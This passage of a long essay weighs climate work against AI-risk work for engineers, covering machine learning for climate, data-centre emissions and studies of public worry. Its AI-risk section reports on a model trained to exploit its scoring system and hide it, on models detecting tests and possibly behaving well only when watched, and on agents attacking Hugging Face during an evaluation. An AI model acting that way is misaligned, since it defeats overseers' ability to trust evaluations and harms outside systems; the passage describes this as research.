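So an engineer in 2015 would probably have cut more emissions by making ordinary batteries 1% cheaper than by joining any of Victor's four companies. That is easier to see now than it was then, and four companies are a small sample. Wesoff points out in *Innovative solar tracker startup Sunfolding has folded* that most venture-backed start-ups fail in any industry. A small chance of a very large success can still justify the attempt. But anyone joining a hardware start-up should ask how much cheaper the existing product will be by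 the time the new one goes on sale.

Victor's general programme has done better than his examples. California had about 770 megawatts of battery storage in 2019 and more than 15,000 in 2025. In a test in July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries there sent an average of 535 megawatts to the grid for two hours, about as much as a gas power station produces. The Climate Modeling Alliance, based at Caltech, is writing its new climate model in Julia. En-ROADS, a free simulator from Climate Interactive and MIT, lets anyone move a slider for a carbon tax or a coal phase-out and see the effect on temperature in 2100. Newspapers still print fixed numbers, though. Victor himself went on to work on the tools. His *Climate Change* (2015), a note in his archive, records that writing the essay led to a kind of crisis and eventually to Dynamicland, his research lab for new ways of computing.

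### Machine learning for the climate

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti, Kaack and colleagues, 2019) appeared four years after Victor's essay and is a similar survey for people who work in machine learning. It has 22 authors and covers 13 areas, from electricity and farming to finance. It marks some uses as "high leverage", where experts had identified a bottleneck that suited machine learning, and others as uncertain. Self-driving cars are uncertain because they might save fuel on each trip but encourage people to travel more. Rolnick, Donti and Kaack also founded Climate Change AI, which runs workshops, gives grants and has helped turn scattered projects into a recognisable field.

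The field's clearest success so far is weather forecasting, a form of adaptation that helps people within weeks. A conventional forecast solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water in millions of boxes around the globe. A machine-learning model learns from about forty years of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over six hours, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put such a model into daily use in February 2025. The centre reported that the model beat its physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast. That summer the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who lose seed if they sow too early.

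Results in other areas are less certain. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI predictions to steer 70 test flights away from air where heat-trapping contrails form. Satellite images showed that this reduced contrails by 54% compared with similar flights. The trial was small, and the flights that avoided contrails burned about 2% more fuel. In materials science, Google DeepMind predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals in 2023, and researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the laboratory's data concluded that none of the 41 was new.

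In most of these areas, an algorithm cuts emissions only once an airline, a utility or a farmer uses it. An engineer who can get good data from a power company and persuade its operators to trust a forecast may contribute more than one who improves the forecasting model by 1%. How much these tools could cut total emissions is disputed.

### What technical work on AI risk consists of

Researchers in interpretability try to find out what is going on inside a model. At each step of its work, a language model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, x, which mean nothing to a person. A common method is to train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a set of features f and then rebuild the original from them:

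f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W, D, b and c are numbers the network learns by making the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the features in f)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The network therefore learns to represent each x with a few features. These features often match ideas that people recognise. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and when they amplified it, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

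Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods could expose a dangerous goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the training data also helped, so it isn't clear how much interpretability contributed. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind found that a much simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at spotting users' harmful requests, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

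Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a web server. An engineer might spend Monday building a virtual machine with a planted flaw and checking that a person can find it. On Tuesday she connects the model to the machine through a program that lets it run commands, and leaves it to make 100 attempts overnight. She spends Wednesday and Thursday mostly reading logs, because a failure may only mean that a tool crashed, and a success may mean that the model found the answer in a file she forgot to remove. On Friday she writes up the result. If the model succeeded in 30 of the 100 attempts, its true success rate is probably between 21% and 39%.

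Models can often detect that they are being tested, which makes behavioural tests harder to trust. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that detects a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so engineers who can build secure test environments are as necessary as those who can design good tests.

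Information security protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Someone who stole them could remove the safeguards and run the model in secret. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in a chip. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection limited to one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

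A security engineer who has worked at a bank would find the work at an AI company familiar. She might review who can read the model's weights, remove permissions that people no longer need, and write software that requires two people to approve any copy. She will also investigate alerts, most of which are harmless, and join exercises in which colleagues try to steal a file. Good security won't make a model's goals safe, but if someone steals the weights, the company's other precautions won't apply to the stolen copy.

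Defences against biological misuse need other skills. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. They tested this only on computers, without making the toxins. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Engineers can also limit the spread of a pathogen, whatever its origin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-UVC lamps, which emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light, cut the live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Cleaner air in hospitals would save lives even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

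If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, they would need a way to detect cheating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run produced each snapshot. They would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre.

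A simpler check would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer sends it a message and measures the time t until a signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is c, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

If a chip replies to a message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Slow cables can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner can't make it seem nearer without stealing the secret key that signs its replies. Protecting that key from an owner who can cut the chip open is a hard problem for electrical engineers. If Jacob Tsimerman is right that a treaty would achieve far more than better theory, work on verification could be very valuable, but only if governments want a treaty.

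### Skills and retraining

The table gives examples for six kinds of engineer. The times are rough estimates of how long someone with a few years' experience would need to become useful, which is much less than it takes to become an expert.

| Engineer | Climate change | AI risk | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Grid control, building simulation, managing home batteries | Evaluation tools, monitoring of agents, security | One to six months for either |
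| Machine learning | Forecasts of weather and power demand, detecting methane leaks | Interpretability, evaluations, safer training methods | Three to twelve months to learn a climate field; up to three for AI risk |
| Electrical | Grid connections, inverters, battery systems | Tamper-resistant chips, location checks | Little for climate; six months to two years for chip security |
| Mechanical | Heat pumps, turbines, industrial heat | Air filtration and protective equipment against engineered pandemics | Little for climate; three to twelve months for biosecurity |
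| Chemical | Cement, steel, clean fuels, battery materials | Detecting pathogens, materials for masks and filters | Little for climate; one to two years for biology |
| Civil | Flood defences, cooler cities, low-carbon concrete | Ventilation that limits infection, physical security of data centres | Little for climate; three to twelve months for AI risk |

The four kinds of engineer at the bottom of the table can usually start climate work immediately. Most of what mechanical, chemical and civil engineers can do about AI risk is protect against pandemics, which helps against misuse but not loss of control. Software and machine-learning engineers have the most freedom to choose between the two problems. ARENA, a free course in London that trains people for technical AI safety, lasts about five weeks and requires some mathematics and programming ability.

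Engineers who retrain early give up less of their careers than people often fear. Two years of study take up 5% of a forty-year career but 20% of the last ten years. Those two years may matter more than later ones, though, if the most important work has to happen soon. Training mainly to write code looks risky, since AI agents already did all the engineering in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. The ability to choose a good question and notice a bad result may stay scarce for longer.

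An engineer can test her interest with a small project before she gives up a job. She could spend a month of evenings repeating a published AI evaluation, or building a small forecasting model with public data from a grid operator. If she dreads each session, she learns more from that than from another estimate of the chance of extinction.

### When does personal fit outweigh the problem?

Suppose that an average worker on one problem does M units of good a year. Someone who is f times as productive as the average takes a job there, and the next-best candidate would have been r times as productive as the average. If the runner-up would otherwise have done nothing useful, the newcomer adds

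M × (f − r)

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, average work on AI risk does five times as much good as average climate work. An engineer with ten years' experience of power grids is four times as productive as the average worker in her field, and the next-best candidate for her job would be 1.5 times as productive as average. In AI safety, she would be 1.1 times as productive as average, and the next-best candidate would be exactly average.

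| | M | f | r | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| AI risk | 5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

She does five times as much good by staying, even though an average worker's work is worth five times as much in AI. The two jobs would be equal only if AI work were worth 25 times as much. But if nobody else could fill either post, r would be zero in both rows, and she would add 4 units in climate and 5.5 in AI, so she should move. In a field that is short of people, whether a post would stay empty matters more than whether she would be exceptionally good at it.

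People differ enough for fit to matter this much. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined the output of more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that the top 5% produced about a quarter of it, or about five times the average per person. The study used measures such as publications and awards, which exaggerate differences when one success makes the next more likely. Engineers in a team may differ less.

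Fit can therefore outweigh a ratio of five or ten, but rarely one of a thousand, such as the largest ratios that career advisers calculate between AI and climate change. The size of the problem is irrelevant, however, if an engineer could not do the work at all (f = 0) or would hate the job and leave within a year.

### Two careers in machine learning

Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the 2019 survey of machine learning for the climate. He also helped create *This Climate Does Not Exist*, a website launched in 2021 that uses AI to show a street view of an address under floodwater. The website was meant to make a distant danger feel personal. Bengio had expected AI as capable as people to take decades or even centuries. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he thought it might take only a few years or decades, and he turned his research to AI safety.

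In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations. It is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One use would be to estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. This avoids relying on the agent to evaluate its own actions, but it works only if the guard system predicts their consequences at least as well as the agent does. Nobody has yet shown that a guard can do this for agents more capable than people.

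Bengio needed almost no retraining because he used machine learning in both fields, and his fame helped him get posts that a newcomer could not, such as leading the international report on AI safety. So while his move is good evidence that a well-informed person can change his mind about which problem is more urgent, it is weaker evidence that a typical climate engineer should make the same move.

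Priya Donti, another author of the survey, kept working on climate and now teaches at MIT. She works on the calculation that grid operators repeat all day to find the cheapest combination of power stations that meets demand without overloading any line. A neural network can estimate the answer quickly, but acting on an estimate that overloads a line could do damage. In 2021, she, Rolnick and Zico Kolter developed a method that corrects the network's estimate until it is within the grid's limits. On a small test grid, the method was about ten times as fast as a standard program, and its solutions cost almost the same. Real grids are far larger, so it may not work as well there. Donti's combined knowledge of machine learning and power systems is hard to replace, and she would lose much of that advantage if she stopped working on power grids.

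### Can employees change their own companies?

An engineer can also try to influence the company she works for. In April 2019 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a letter asking Amazon for a plan to stop using fossil fuels, and more than 8,700 employees signed it. Shareholders voted down the group's proposal that May, so the employees planned a walkout for 20 September. The day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net-zero emissions by 2040 and announced an order for 100,000 electric vans.

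The timing suggests that the campaign helped, although Amazon was also under pressure from customers and investors. Its reported emissions still rose by about a third between 2019 and 2024, to 68 million tonnes. Sales more than doubled in that time, so Amazon emitted less per dollar of sales, but that doesn't help the climate if total emissions keep growing. Amazon also fired two of the group's leaders in 2020 and settled a labour complaint about the firings the following year.

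AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because they are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. They used that power to defend the company's leader rather than to slow the company down, and many had a financial interest because a sale of employee shares was pending. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked in June 2024 for the right to warn the public about dangers without losing their jobs or shares.

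In July 2026, AI workers addressed the pace of AI development in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, the heads of three big AI companies also called for a slowdown. The letter may have influenced them, but the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation happened in the same period, so the letter's effect is even harder to isolate than that of the Amazon walkout.

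Amazon employees who pushed for climate action had an easier task than employees who want AI companies to slow down. They could ask for things anyone can count, such as vans and tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas an AI company can claim to be slowing down without changing much. Amazon could also buy electric vans without losing customers to a rival, while an AI company that slows down alone may lose both customers and staff. The AI employees therefore need to organise at several companies at once and ask for something outsiders can check, such as a limit on the computing power used in training.

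The two kinds of campaign have started to merge. In November 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice organised another letter, which more than 1,000 employees signed anonymously. They accused Amazon of rushing to develop AI at the expense of its climate goals, and asked it to run its data centres on clean energy and give workers a say in how it uses AI.

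## Does AI help or harm the climate?

AI's electricity use causes about 0.2% of the carbon dioxide that people emit by burning fuel, though the amount is growing fast. Existing AI tools could prevent several times the emissions of all data centres, but only if companies and governments adopt them far more widely than they do now. Some technologists go further and claim that building advanced AI is the best climate policy. Their claim depends on several doubtful premises and leaves out the danger from AI.

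### How much electricity does AI use?

AI models run in data centres, buildings full of servers that also handle email, video and banking. All data centres together used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025 they used 485 TWh, 17% more. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in 2026, projects 950 TWh for 2030. By November the agency had raised its projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

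AI's share of data-centre electricity use is harder to estimate because ordinary data centres also run some AI. Electricity use at AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that this growth will require an extra 350 TWh a year, more than Great Britain uses. If an extra 350 TWh would triple their consumption, AI-focused centres used about 175 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the data-centre total. Their share would reach about half by 2030.

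The energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more every year. Replacing every ordinary web search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Total consumption is still rising because more people use AI, and because making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer. Energy use is therefore a concern for a company that runs thousands of agents all day, but not for an engineer asking a chatbot her own questions.

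### How much carbon dioxide is that?

Emissions are the electricity used multiplied by the grid intensity, the carbon dioxide that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour. IEA's *AI and climate change* attributes about 180 million tonnes to data centres in 2024. Dividing that by the 415 TWh they used gives an intensity of about 434 grams per kilowatt-hour, which the table also applies to 2025. For 2030, the table uses the IEA's newer forecast, reported in Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, that data-centre emissions will rise by 70%.

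| | Electricity | Carbon dioxide | Compared with all fuel burning in 2024 (35,000 million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2024 | 415 TWh | 180 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 210 million tonnes | 0.6% |
| AI-focused centres, 2025 | About 175 TWh | About 76 million tonnes | 0.2% |
| All data centres, 2030 | 1,000 TWh | About 360 million tonnes | 1.0% |

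Hattiangadi and colleagues are therefore right that AI's electricity use will make warming worse, but the effect is small. Nearly all of the climate problem would remain if every data centre closed. Still, data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions will grow, while most others' should be flat or falling by 2030. In the IEA's fastest scenario, data centre emissions reach about 500 million tonnes in 2035, according to RiEnergia.

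The same AI model can cause several times as much pollution in one place as in another, so an average carbon intensity can be misleading. A gas power station emits about 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and a coal station emits more than twice that. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI centres. In the European Union, renewables should supply around 70%.

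Developers are planning much more gas power than these projections imply. In August 2026 they were planning about 180 gigawatts linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's gas capacity, according to UA.News' *Data center emissions to rise by 70% by 2030*. If all those plants were built and ran 60% of the time, they would emit about 380 million tonnes a year, more than the table's 2030 figure for all the world's data centres.

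Developers will probably build only some of them. The IEA used satellite images to check American projects that would burn gas at data centres, and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centres by 2030, which at the same rate of use would emit about 30 to 60 million tonnes a year. But a gas plant can run for decades, so one built in 2028 may still be emitting in 2055.

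### What do the companies report?

Google and Microsoft both set climate targets for 2030, and then their emissions rose. Google's increased by 48% from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft's by 29% from 2020 to 2023 (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). These periods cover only the beginning of the AI boom. Much of Microsoft's increase came from the steel, concrete and chips in new data centres. The IEA's totals leave out such emissions, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out, so AI's footprint is larger than the table suggests.

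Company figures can also make electricity look cleaner than it is. Google reported that its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12% in 2024, although they used 27% more electricity. It could report a fall because it subtracts the clean power it buys. A company may buy enough solar power to match its yearly consumption and still run its servers on gas every night. Matching demand hour by hour is a stricter test. In 2022, Google's data centres in northern Europe ran on renewable power more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 20% for those in Asia, according to the United Nations University.

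### Estimating the emissions AI could prevent

Most estimates of AI's benefits multiply a few quantities. Let E be the emissions from some activity, a the share of it in which people adopt the AI tool, s the fraction the tool saves, and r the fraction of that saving they lose by doing more of the activity, which economists call the rebound effect. The emissions avoided are

E × a × s × (1 − r)

As an invented example, suppose heating and cooling a country's offices emits 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. If an AI tool cuts an office's emissions by 10%, 40% of offices adopt it and a quarter of the saving is lost to rebound, it prevents 3 million tonnes a year. Engineers can measure the 10% saving in a trial, but the figures for adoption and rebound are usually guesses because they depend on what millions of people will do.

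The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes a year in 2035, not counting any breakthroughs. In transport, better routes and driving save 5 to 10% of fuel. In buildings, better control of heating and air conditioning saves about 10% of energy. Choosing a better mix of fuels for a cement kiln improves its energy efficiency by more than 2%. AI also helps satellites find methane leaks and helps grid operators use more wind and solar power.

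The total saving of 1,400 million tonnes is about four times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035 in its central case, and three times what they emit in its fastest-growth case. A quarter of the saving would roughly offset data centres' emissions in the central case. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. The 1,400 million tonnes is therefore not a forecast, because it assumes that adoption goes well.

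In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger total, 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035, from only three parts of the economy. They include greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which matter a lot in farming. They rate each clean product on price, appeal and ease of getting it, using a five-point scale. They then convert the ratings into a market share using S-shaped curves, based on how people took up similar technologies in the past, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Finally, they improve the ratings to reflect what AI might do and calculate how much the market share grows.

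| Part of the economy | What AI would do | Avoided per year by 2035 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast supply and demand, so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more | 1,800 |
| Meat and dairy | Find tastier and cheaper substitute proteins | 900–3,000 |
| Cars | Help people share vehicles, cut battery costs and place chargers better | 500–600 |

The range for meat and dairy combines two scenarios. Substitutes would have 8 to 14% of the market without AI's help, 18 to 33% with it in an ambitious scenario, and 27 to 50% with it in a highly ambitious one, where they also cost no more than conventional meat and dairy. Taste and price are obstacles, and American sales of plant-based meat have fallen since 2021. AI may help to find better proteins, but no one has shown that it can raise substitutes' share to half the market.

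The electricity figure also looks too high. Forecasting raises output by recovering power that operators would otherwise have to waste, but most large grids waste less than a tenth of their wind and solar output. If AI raised that output by 5% instead of 20%, the saving would fall to about 450 million tonnes, and the low end of the whole estimate would fall to about 1,900 million tonnes. That is only slightly above Stern and colleagues' highest estimate for data centres, 1,600 million tonnes.

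They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out rebound effects and anything AI does for polluting industries. The second omission matters because oil companies already use AI to find and produce oil. They also leave out most of industry and any help AI gives to policymakers and investors, and including these would raise the total. Their work is useful for showing where large savings might come from, but subtracting data-centre emissions from their total would not give AI's net effect.

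### What has anyone measured?

Measured savings are much smaller than modelled ones because they come from particular buildings and machines. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the better tests, in which researchers at Google and DeepMind let an AI system run the cooling equipment at two real sites and compared it with the usual controls. The AI system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. That fits the IEA's figure of 10% for buildings, but many of the world's buildings lack the sensors and controls to do the same, and a test at two sites can't show how many.

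Other well-known numbers need more care. DeepMind's forecasts let wind farm owners promise deliveries a day ahead, which raised the value of their power, not their output, by about 20%. Amazon says it has avoided more than 3 million tonnes of packaging since 2015 with the help of an AI system that picks the right box, but that total includes savings from its other packaging improvements. The small contrail trial with American Airlines did measure AI's effect.

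AI can help find methane leaks, but people still have to fix them, and a better detection model would make little difference to leaks they already know about. The UN Environment Programme runs a system that uses satellites and AI to spot large leaks and then alerts the government or company responsible. In 2024 it reported sending about 1,200 alerts and getting a substantive response to roughly 1% of them. A year later the response rate had risen to 12%.

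The energy industry has similar trouble using AI. Companies the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Limited access to data is another, since only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that make electricity data open. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. A line can safely carry more current when wind and cold air cool it, so an operator who knows the conditions can send more power through it. But an operator who doesn't trust the software will keep to the old limit.

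### Could rebound and growth cancel the savings?

An energy saving can disappear if it makes an activity cheaper or easier, because people may do more of it. If self-driving software cuts the fuel a car burns per kilometre by 10%, but people then drive 11% farther, they burn about as much as before. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which would make the saving more likely to disappear. The extra driving would do less damage in electric cars charged with clean power.

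The economic growth that AI brings could raise energy use more than data centres do. The IEA, working with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that higher productivity from an AI boom could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by then, or about 3% of the energy that consumers use, if people overcome the barriers to adopting them. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that the growth could cancel most or all of the savings.

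AI-driven growth would still make people richer, and some of the extra energy would run air conditioners in places that badly need them. Using more energy causes more warming only if the energy comes from fossil fuels. The IEA found that energy policies and technologies affect demand far more than any boost from AI does. Whether AI helps or harms the climate therefore depends a great deal on decisions unrelated to AI, such as how quickly a country allows solar farms to connect to its grid.

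### Is advanced AI the best climate policy?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known version of this claim on 1 October 2024. He spoke at an energy conference held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect. He said that we won't hit the climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as ITPro reports. He argued that AI's enormous needs would far exceed any savings from conservation, according to TechSpot. The previous month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI.

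In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus replies that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and that we should take this conflict of interest seriously. I agree, but Schmidt could still be right. His argument holds only if the world will miss its climate goals without advanced AI, limiting AI would do little for the climate, advanced AI will find remedies that people wouldn't find in time, and people will then use them. Building such AI quickly is justified only if the benefit also exceeds any extra danger.

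Schmidt is mostly right about the climate goals. Even on the path that the IEA designed to limit warming to 1.5°C, temperatures first reach 1.7°C and stay above the limit for decades, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. But each further tenth of a degree still does harm. He is also right that limiting AI would cut emissions only slightly, since data centres would produce about 1% of them even in 2030. This weakens the case for restricting AI for the climate's sake, but it isn't evidence that AI can fix the climate.

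The premise about new remedies is the most interesting. Stern and colleagues cite the IEA's estimate that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA lowered that share to about 35% in 2023 because several technologies had reached the market. That is still a large share, and cheap clean cement or jet fuel would be very valuable. If AI could do decades of materials research in a few years, it might help more than all efficiency tools combined. There is little sign of this yet in clean energy, where the new materials that have been predicted are more impressive than those that have been manufactured.

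People would also have to use what AI discovered, and they are slow to use what they already have, as Friedman argues. Solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps are already on sale. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, governments failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35% of the world's energy use with electricity by 2035. The IEA projects 28 to 29% under present policies, up from 23% in 2025. The blockade of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz has probably done more to speed up electrification in 2026 than any AI model, because it frightened the governments of countries that import fuel.

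Waiting for AI before cutting emissions would increase warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and cuts that steadily to zero over 30 years, it emits 600 billion tonnes in total. If it waits ten years for AI and then follows the same plan, it emits 1,000 billion. The extra 400 billion tonnes would add about 0.2°C, which would cause about 9 million more deaths by 2100, based on linear interpolation between Bressler's estimates. To avoid those extra emissions, AI would have to help the world reach zero in 10 years instead of 30 once the wait ended. AI could instead help remove the extra carbon dioxide from the air, but that would cost $40 trillion at $100 a tonne, and existing machines cost several times as much per tonne.

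Schmidt could answer that nobody has to wait, because governments can build solar farms and AI at the same time. The question is then whether faster AI development would help the climate enough to be worth its risks. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would immediately halve the world's emissions. Getting it five years earlier would avoid 100 billion tonnes of emissions, which would prevent about 0.05°C of warming and 2 million deaths by 2100. If speeding up AI raised the chance of human extinction by 0.03 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel that benefit.

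Someone who thinks loss of control is practically impossible can dismiss that calculation. For anyone else, the climate is a poor reason to hurry AI development. There may be better reasons, such as curing diseases, but the same objection about risk applies to them.

### Working on AI for the sake of the climate

An engineer who wants to use AI against warming should estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a project would prevent beyond what others would have prevented anyway. A cement works that makes a million tonnes of cement a year emits very roughly 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from its fuel, so software that saves 2% of the fuel prevents about 5,000 tonnes a year. If she gets it into 50 such plants that would not otherwise have had it, it prevents a million tonnes in four years. On Bressler's estimates, that saves 100 to 200 lives this century. Most of her work would be in the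 plants, repairing sensors and convincing the kiln operators to use the software.

She might do even more by cutting a data centre's emissions. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses about 0.88 TWh and, at the average intensity in the table, emits about 380,000 tonnes, which is more than her cement software would prevent in a year. If she works for an AI company and persuades it to pay for new wind farms and batteries instead of a gas plant, she could prevent much of that. The clean power has to be new, because if the company buys the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's former customers may have to use gas power instead. She could also move computing that isn't urgent to hours when the grid has spare solar power.

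Joining a company to build the most advanced models is much harder to justify on climate grounds. Software for kilns, cooling systems and leak detection doesn't need a model smarter than people, and the company would probably build its next model without her. If she believes that advanced AI will soon design a better battery or a new kind of cement, she could prepare to put those inventions to use. Someone will still have to test the cement for years, finance a factory and convince building inspectors that the cement won't crack.

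## Does attention to one problem take it from the other?

Warnings about AI have probably not made people worry much less about climate change, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. News coverage of climate change has fallen sharply, but it peaked a year before ChatGPT appeared. AI safety is too small a field to have taken much money or many engineers from climate work. Commercial AI is big enough to have taken a lot of both, but the available data can't show how much.

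### Do people have a limited supply of worry?

In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in the magazine Noema that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably draw attention away from more pressing matters, including climate change, because people and institutions have limited attention.

According to a psychological idea called the finite pool of worry, people have limited emotional resources, so when one worry grows, the others shrink. Elke Weber developed the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm it, because more people then doubted that climate change was real or serious.

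The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, since it was sudden, frightening and unrelated to the climate. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as they had in 2019. On the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID.

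People talked about the climate less during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a location attached in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that people in the United States, Italy and China also paid less attention to climate change as they paid more attention to COVID and worried about it more, but they did not worry about climate change less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

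Neither result is conclusive. A third of the people in the first British survey did not answer the second, and large climate protests between the two could have offset an effect of COVID. Climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger as COVID cases and deaths rose, which the finite pool of worry would predict. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress and sleep in young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. Still, if a pandemic that kept people at home for months hardly changed their views on climate change, news stories about AI seem unlikely to change them much.

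People can worry about a problem as much as ever and still want the government to deal with other things first. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether various issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) compares yearly changes in the share calling climate change and the economy top priorities from 2008 to 2024. The correlation was −0.77, and for each percentage point that climate change gained, the economy lost about 0.8 points on average. Respondents could call every issue a top priority, so the question didn't force this pattern. But a recession could push the two answers in opposite directions even if the issues don't compete for attention, and the comparison doesn't include AI.

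Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026) reports a similar gap. Climate change ranks about 11th among the issues that worry people most now, behind inflation, crime and unemployment, but first among global risks for the next five to ten years. More immediate problems seem to push climate change down the first ranking much more than the second.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests a narrower version of the accusation, that stories about extinction by AI make people less concerned about the harm AI does now, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

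They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

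As intended, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harm by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction would have lowered them. In the third, that increase was smaller and could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

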